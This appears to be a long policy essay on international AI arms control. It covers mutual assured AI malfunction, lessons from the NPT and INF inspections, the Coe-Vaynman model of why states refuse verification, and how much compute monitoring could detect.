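Even without an agreement, states might restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes this and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear powers from attacking each other. A state that tried to gain a decisive lead in AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The paper argues that the leading powers are already roughly in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

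A rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then use hackers or insiders to secretly sabotage training runs, launch more open cyberattacks on data centers and their power supplies, and finally bomb them. To keep a crisis from escalating, the proposal recommends that governments explain these steps to each other in advance and build data centers far from cities. It also favors enough transparency to keep a government from attacking a harmless project by mistake.

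Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable. A rival might not notice that an AI project was close to a dangerous capability, especially if the last step was a better algorithm. Supporters can reply that the threat of sabotage can deter even if detection is uncertain, because a government may hesitate to spend a fortune on a project that its rival will probably discover and wreck. Spies also have many ways into a project with thousands of staff. This reply is fairly convincing for projects on today's scale but less so for small ones.

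It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI systems that improve themselves with little human help. AI already assists with AI research, so there may be no obvious moment when that begins. Governments could agree on a line, such as a compute threshold, but they would need inspectors to verify compliance, which would make the arrangement more like a treaty.

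The comparison with mutual assured destruction is also partly misleading, because nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas this plan requires a government to strike first at a country that has attacked nobody. The plan is closer to the bombing of Iran, which was followed by another war eight months later. Supporters can point out that the early steps kill no one, and that fear of the later ones might persuade both sides to negotiate. But covert sabotage usually only delays a program, as Stuxnet did, so a government that relied on it might have to keep escalating.

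### If the United States or China leaves

Most of these responses would fail against the two leading AI powers. Both have nuclear weapons and can veto Security Council action, and each could do serious economic damage to any country that imposed sanctions. MIRI's draft obliges members not to treat a justified strike as provocation, but neither government could bomb the other's data centers and count on it to keep that promise.

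A chip embargo would be a weak threat against China because the United States already restricts China's access to the best chips. China would have more to lose if an agreement first relaxed those restrictions in return for inspections. If the United States withdrew from the agreement, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory withhold chipmaking equipment, chips and memory. But all three rely on the United States for their security, and five American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power.

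The main penalty for withdrawing from an AI agreement would be that the other side stopped complying too. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits. The prospect of losing the other side's compliance deters a state only if it prefers mutual restraint to a race. A country that is behind has good reason to fear a race, but a leader that expects to win may not. In 2026, the leader was the United States, which had already left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal.

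Shared control of data centers would give even the country ahead in AI a reason to stay in the agreement, because its rival could shut down part of its computing power the day it withdrew. But each government would have to trust the other not to use this ability in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

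## Why states would accept inspection and what they would have to reveal

The other members of an AI agreement could do little to punish the United States or China, so both countries would have to gain something by joining. Inspection also carries a risk, because inspectors who can tell whether a government is keeping its promise usually learn other things about the country, which a rival may find useful.

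### What states received for giving up the bomb

President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads nuclear grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine *Asterisk* (2023) that even countries of modest means could have built the bomb with enough effort. Most weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it.

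The NPT changed that calculation for its members. They got civilian technology and a promise of disarmament with no set date. They also got inspections that let them show their neighbors they were not building a bomb, which gave the neighbors less reason to build one. Alliances gave some states another reason to abstain. The United States repeated its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions within its own bloc.

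The treaty was weak on its own, and France, China, India and Israel were among the states that stayed out at first. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries listed equipment they would export only under IAEA safeguards. According to Robichaud, it took three decades and several shocks to make the regime strong.

Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche give the treaty less credit in a *Foreign Affairs* essay from September 2026, which Minval Politika published in Russian. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their early weapons programs under heavy American pressure, including threats to end military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb enough to withstand the pressure, and they got it. On this reading, the bargain worked mainly on states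 that had other reasons to abstain. On AI, Washington and Beijing look more like the four states that withstood the pressure.

### What an AI agreement could offer

Access to chips is the obvious counterpart to civilian nuclear technology. Panda and LaRoche describe a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could own powerful AI chips. MIRI's draft has a similar members-only rule. Access to chips would matter most to countries that want their own large data centers, because a country content to download a free model can get much of what it needs without joining.

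Some American allies might agree not to train frontier models in exchange for an AI equivalent of alliance protection, in which the United States promised them its best models and help defending their networks. They would probably want firm guarantees, because the June 2026 directive against Anthropic cut off foreign users overnight. They might also ask the United States to limit its own AI. The nuclear precedent for this is discouraging, because the superpowers still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended, two decades after the NPT took effect.

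The NPT is a poor guide to what the United States and China could offer each other, because it let the leading nuclear powers of its day keep their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it as uneasy partners who both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Washington and Beijing could make a similar deal to keep frontier AI for themselves and deny chips to everyone else. That would probably be the easiest AI treaty for them to sign, but it would not restrain either of the countries most likely to train a dangerous model first.

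A deal that restrained two rival states would have to make each safer from the other. Klyman and Piliero suggest sharing safety technology, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons with a code. But a government wants its rival to have such locks even without a deal, so it can hardly withhold them to obtain inspections.

Both countries might gain more by slowing down together, but Kluth explains in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that neither wants to, because the leader sees no reason to stop and the country just behind cannot ease off without losing. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker predicted in 2023 that states would tolerate a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a low priority, but that this might change as the risks became more pressing. The 2026 summits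 suggest some change, though neither side offered to admit inspectors.

### Why inspection puts governments off

Two rivals that build up their arms at the same rate end up roughly where they started, but poorer. They could agree to keep the same balance at lower cost, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspection because it would reveal more than whether they are complying. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

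Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a small adjustment for the value of future payoffs, the first state will keep its promise if

(λ + (1 − λ) × τ) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that fails. S is what the two states save by having an agreement, all of which can go toward rewarding compliance. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the profit it can expect from trying.

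Suppose an attempt costs 1 unit and has a 10 percent chance of success, and the agreement saves 10 units. The other side must detect at least 33 percent of failed attempts if the weapons are worth 50 units, and at least 89 percent if they are worth 100. A state that expects AI to bring a decisive advantage would therefore be hard to reassure with light monitoring.

If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states in the model could always find a level of monitoring that worked, however tempting it was to cheat. When inspection also exposes weaknesses, a deal is possible only if the least monitoring that would reassure one side is still safe for the other.

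Coe and Vaynman tested this against three historical periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because spies could easily spot a ship that took years to build. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in civilian factories, because those factories could switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen, which might have made France doubt that Britain could protect it.

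In Iraq, a more extreme case, the office that hid the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting against him. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even after it had suspended those programs. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes get around the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Later it proposed stationing inspectors at a single factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, about thirty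 Americans lived beside the plant in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Both governments knew that some violations would go undetected.

These cases fit the theory well, though governments had other motives, and it is hard to show that secrecy decided each outcome. A large training cluster is big and slow to build, like a battleship, but its inside is more like the aircraft factory. The theory also suggests that commercial data centers that do no military work would be easier to inspect, since they hold fewer state secrets. Governments could make inspections more acceptable by moving their military computing to separate sites, although inspectors would still need some way to check those sites.

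### Daley's warning rule

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) applies this argument to a rule under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips, and would let a joint body monitor it. The rule would not restrict what they trained, so the benefit to each would be early warning of what the other was doing.

Even this modest rule depends on what the two states expect from a small lead. Warning is useful to both if neither expects the lead to last, but a leading state that expects a lasting advantage from getting there first would lose by announcing its plans.

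Under the rule, AI companies and data centers would keep tamper-evident records. The joint body would receive narrow reports based on these records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access if the two did not match. To do this well, it might want to know how the chips were connected, how busy they were, and what they were running. From those details it could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company organizes its training.

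Better monitoring technology can make this worse. Even repeated reports that confirm only that training runs stayed within the rules may reveal the timing of a company's experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and supply records, they may reveal when its next model is due. A rival can also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI, so a government has to consider what its reports might reveal to future systems.

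Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, leaving the other side less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement on the other side cite this doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. A more powerful monitor can therefore make a deal harder to reach.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) argues that monitoring technology reduces the tension between verification and secrecy when it works without the other state's consent, as satellites do, because the agreement then exposes nothing new. It also helps when the inspected state can check exactly what an instrument collects. Technology that makes hiding easier increases the tension because inspectors then need to see more.

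Daley's main remedy is therefore to design monitoring so that the inspected side can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The traffic gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed is an example, because inspectors would receive only hashes until they asked for particular records. Daley would have testers measure how much such systems leak when someone queries them repeatedly or combines the answers with other data.

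Daley also recommends testing possible evasion methods before a treaty debate begins, with independent replication and stated margins of error. Similar work for the nuclear test ban took scientists two decades. He expects these steps to slow the loop but not break it. Nobody has yet measured how much a determined state could hide from compute monitoring, so it is unclear how strong the loop would be. The INF negotiators escaped a similar loop by settling for less access.

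### What the record of inspections suggests

In April 2026, Uppsala University brought together about 60 people for two days to study its Alva Myrdal Centre's database of arms control agreements. Several teams later published short articles, which are best read as preliminary.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their strongest form of oversight. Independent verification ranks highest, followed by states' own reports and then consultation alone. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements had no oversight. Seventeen new agreements with independent verification appeared in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. New START, one of those two, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

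The 40 percent figure is less worrying than it sounds, because governments may leave out inspections when they can already see what they need to, as the naval treaties show. The decline since the 1990s is more worrying for AI, because an agreement on training would need governments to cooperate with inspections inside buildings.

Another team asked whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

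- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspectors are independent
- whether inspections happen automatically
- provisions for national monitoring, such as by satellite
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

The team chose the weights, giving most to access and the number of mechanisms. High-risk agreements scored about 14 points higher than low-risk ones on average, but there were large exceptions.

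| Agreement | Who accepted verification | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union | 58.7 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | 53.7 |
| 2015 Iran deal | Iran | 48.8 |
| Open Skies, on observation flights | Many states | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Many states | 17.4 |
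| Seabed Treaty | Many states | 13.8 |

Biological weapons are hardly less dangerous than missiles, so the team attributes the differences in score mainly to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to insist on strict checks. This equality can't fully explain the scores, because the Iran deal ranks fourth even though only Iran accepted inspections under it. Strict verification may be easier to negotiate when few states have to accept inspections, which would favor starting with a US-China agreement. The scores are based on what a treaty provides for on paper, so they are weak evidence of how well it worked.

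Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties to see who does the inspecting. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47 percent of the time. Those institutions relied on cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

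One proposal for a multilateral AI treaty would create an organization to monitor data centers continuously. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a visit from its inspectors, because states rarely accuse a country with a powerful ally. Recruitment could be a problem, as IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Given this pay gap, the United States and China would more likely inspect each other.

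All three analyses use the database, which contains only agreements that governments reached, so they cannot show why other negotiations failed. Coe and Vaynman's case studies are better evidence on that question, though they cover far fewer cases.

### Objections to the nuclear model

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear analogy. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz (AI Frontiers, 2025), rejects the analogy as a basis for policy. They argue in part that a slightly better model is only slightly more useful, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

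Arms control has often limited things that vary by degree, as when the naval treaties capped tonnage and gun size. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon matters less when a hundred are allowed. Looser inspection might likewise be enough for a gradual technology, as long as small violations did not add up. Kahn and Horowitz allow that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, but call the idea unproven. If it did give such an advantage, the nuclear comparison would be closer and inspection would have to be much stricter.

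They also argue that AI has no input that suppliers can reliably withhold. Chip smuggling and China's own chip production support this claim, and both are strong objections to a regime in which a few suppliers deny chips to everyone else. The claim matters less for an agreement between rivals that both keep their chips and declare them.

Private companies build most AI. In 2023 they produced 51 notable models and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* observes that the heads of a few companies decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) adds that these companies can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations.

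Treaties can regulate companies through their governments. The Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers private chemical plants. But a government has to be able to control its companies before it can make promises on their behalf. LaRoche and Panda (2026) accordingly argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Governments could do both at once, since a national register of chips would help with each.

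The nuclear record is another weak point. Besides the four states that acquired nuclear weapons, Panda and LaRoche point to the Cuban missile crisis, when a Soviet submarine nearly used a nuclear torpedo, as evidence that luck helped prevent nuclear war. They add that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Supporters can fairly reply that nine nuclear-armed states are much better than 25, and that weak early rules can improve later. The second point is less reassuring for AI because governments probably won't have three decades to improve the rules.

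Kahn and Horowitz would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. These bodies work well when members want the same outcome, as airlines and governments do with safe flights, but they have no good way to deal with a state that gains by secretly breaking the rules.

States could also use some of the tools of nuclear verification without copying its institutions. Krawec's tool-by-tool review of IAEA methods takes this approach, and Panda and McKeon, who dislike many nuclear analogies, think the nuclear experience does help with verification. A seal on a network port or a random sample of serial numbers works the same way whether or not AI resembles a nuclear weapon. Inspectors would still need the authority to use these tools, and that authority has to come from a political agreement.

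### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. As Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. The two countries also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

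No scientist could have said which number was right. If seismographs recorded 100 ambiguous events in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random, three visits would have a 27 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 53 percent chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. Scientists can estimate these odds, but a government still has to decide whether a 27 percent risk of exposure would deter its rival, and whether four more visits are worth the extra spying they would allow.

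Opponents of a nuclear test ban also used technical doubts to argue against it. A country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but this depended on geology and on keeping the digging secret. Opponents assumed that it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Training spread over many small sites could cause a similar dispute over AI.

For AI, negotiators would have to decide how large a violation inspectors must catch, how likely they must be to catch it, and how soon. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If inspectors had a 5 percent chance of finding it each month, they would have a 39 percent chance of finding it before the run finished. At 20 percent a month, that chance would rise to 88 percent. A site ten times as large would be easier to see, but it would finish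 the run in a month, giving inspectors only that long to find it.

The United States and China would probably set different standards for how much cheating they would tolerate. The United States might tolerate a secret Chinese project that gained three months if it believed its own lead was a year, but not if its lead was only three months. China would worry about American cheating that made the US lead too large to close.

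A rule that sets the same percentage for both countries might also favor one of them. Suppose each country agreed to tolerate 1 percent of the other's chips being unaccounted for. On the estimates used earlier, the five largest American owners have about 14 million H100-equivalents, and China has about 1.8 million on its territory. One percent of the American chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks, while 1 percent of the Chinese chips would need more than five months. China would have good reason to ask that the limit be a fixed number of chips instead. The United States would then have to account for a much larger stock much more precisely, and open more of its data centers to do it.

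Panda and McKeon warn against judging verification by the worst case, since some way of cheating will always be conceivable. Even an imperfect inspection system can leave both governments knowing more about each other's training runs than they would without an agreement, provided neither relaxes its precautions more than the inspections justify.
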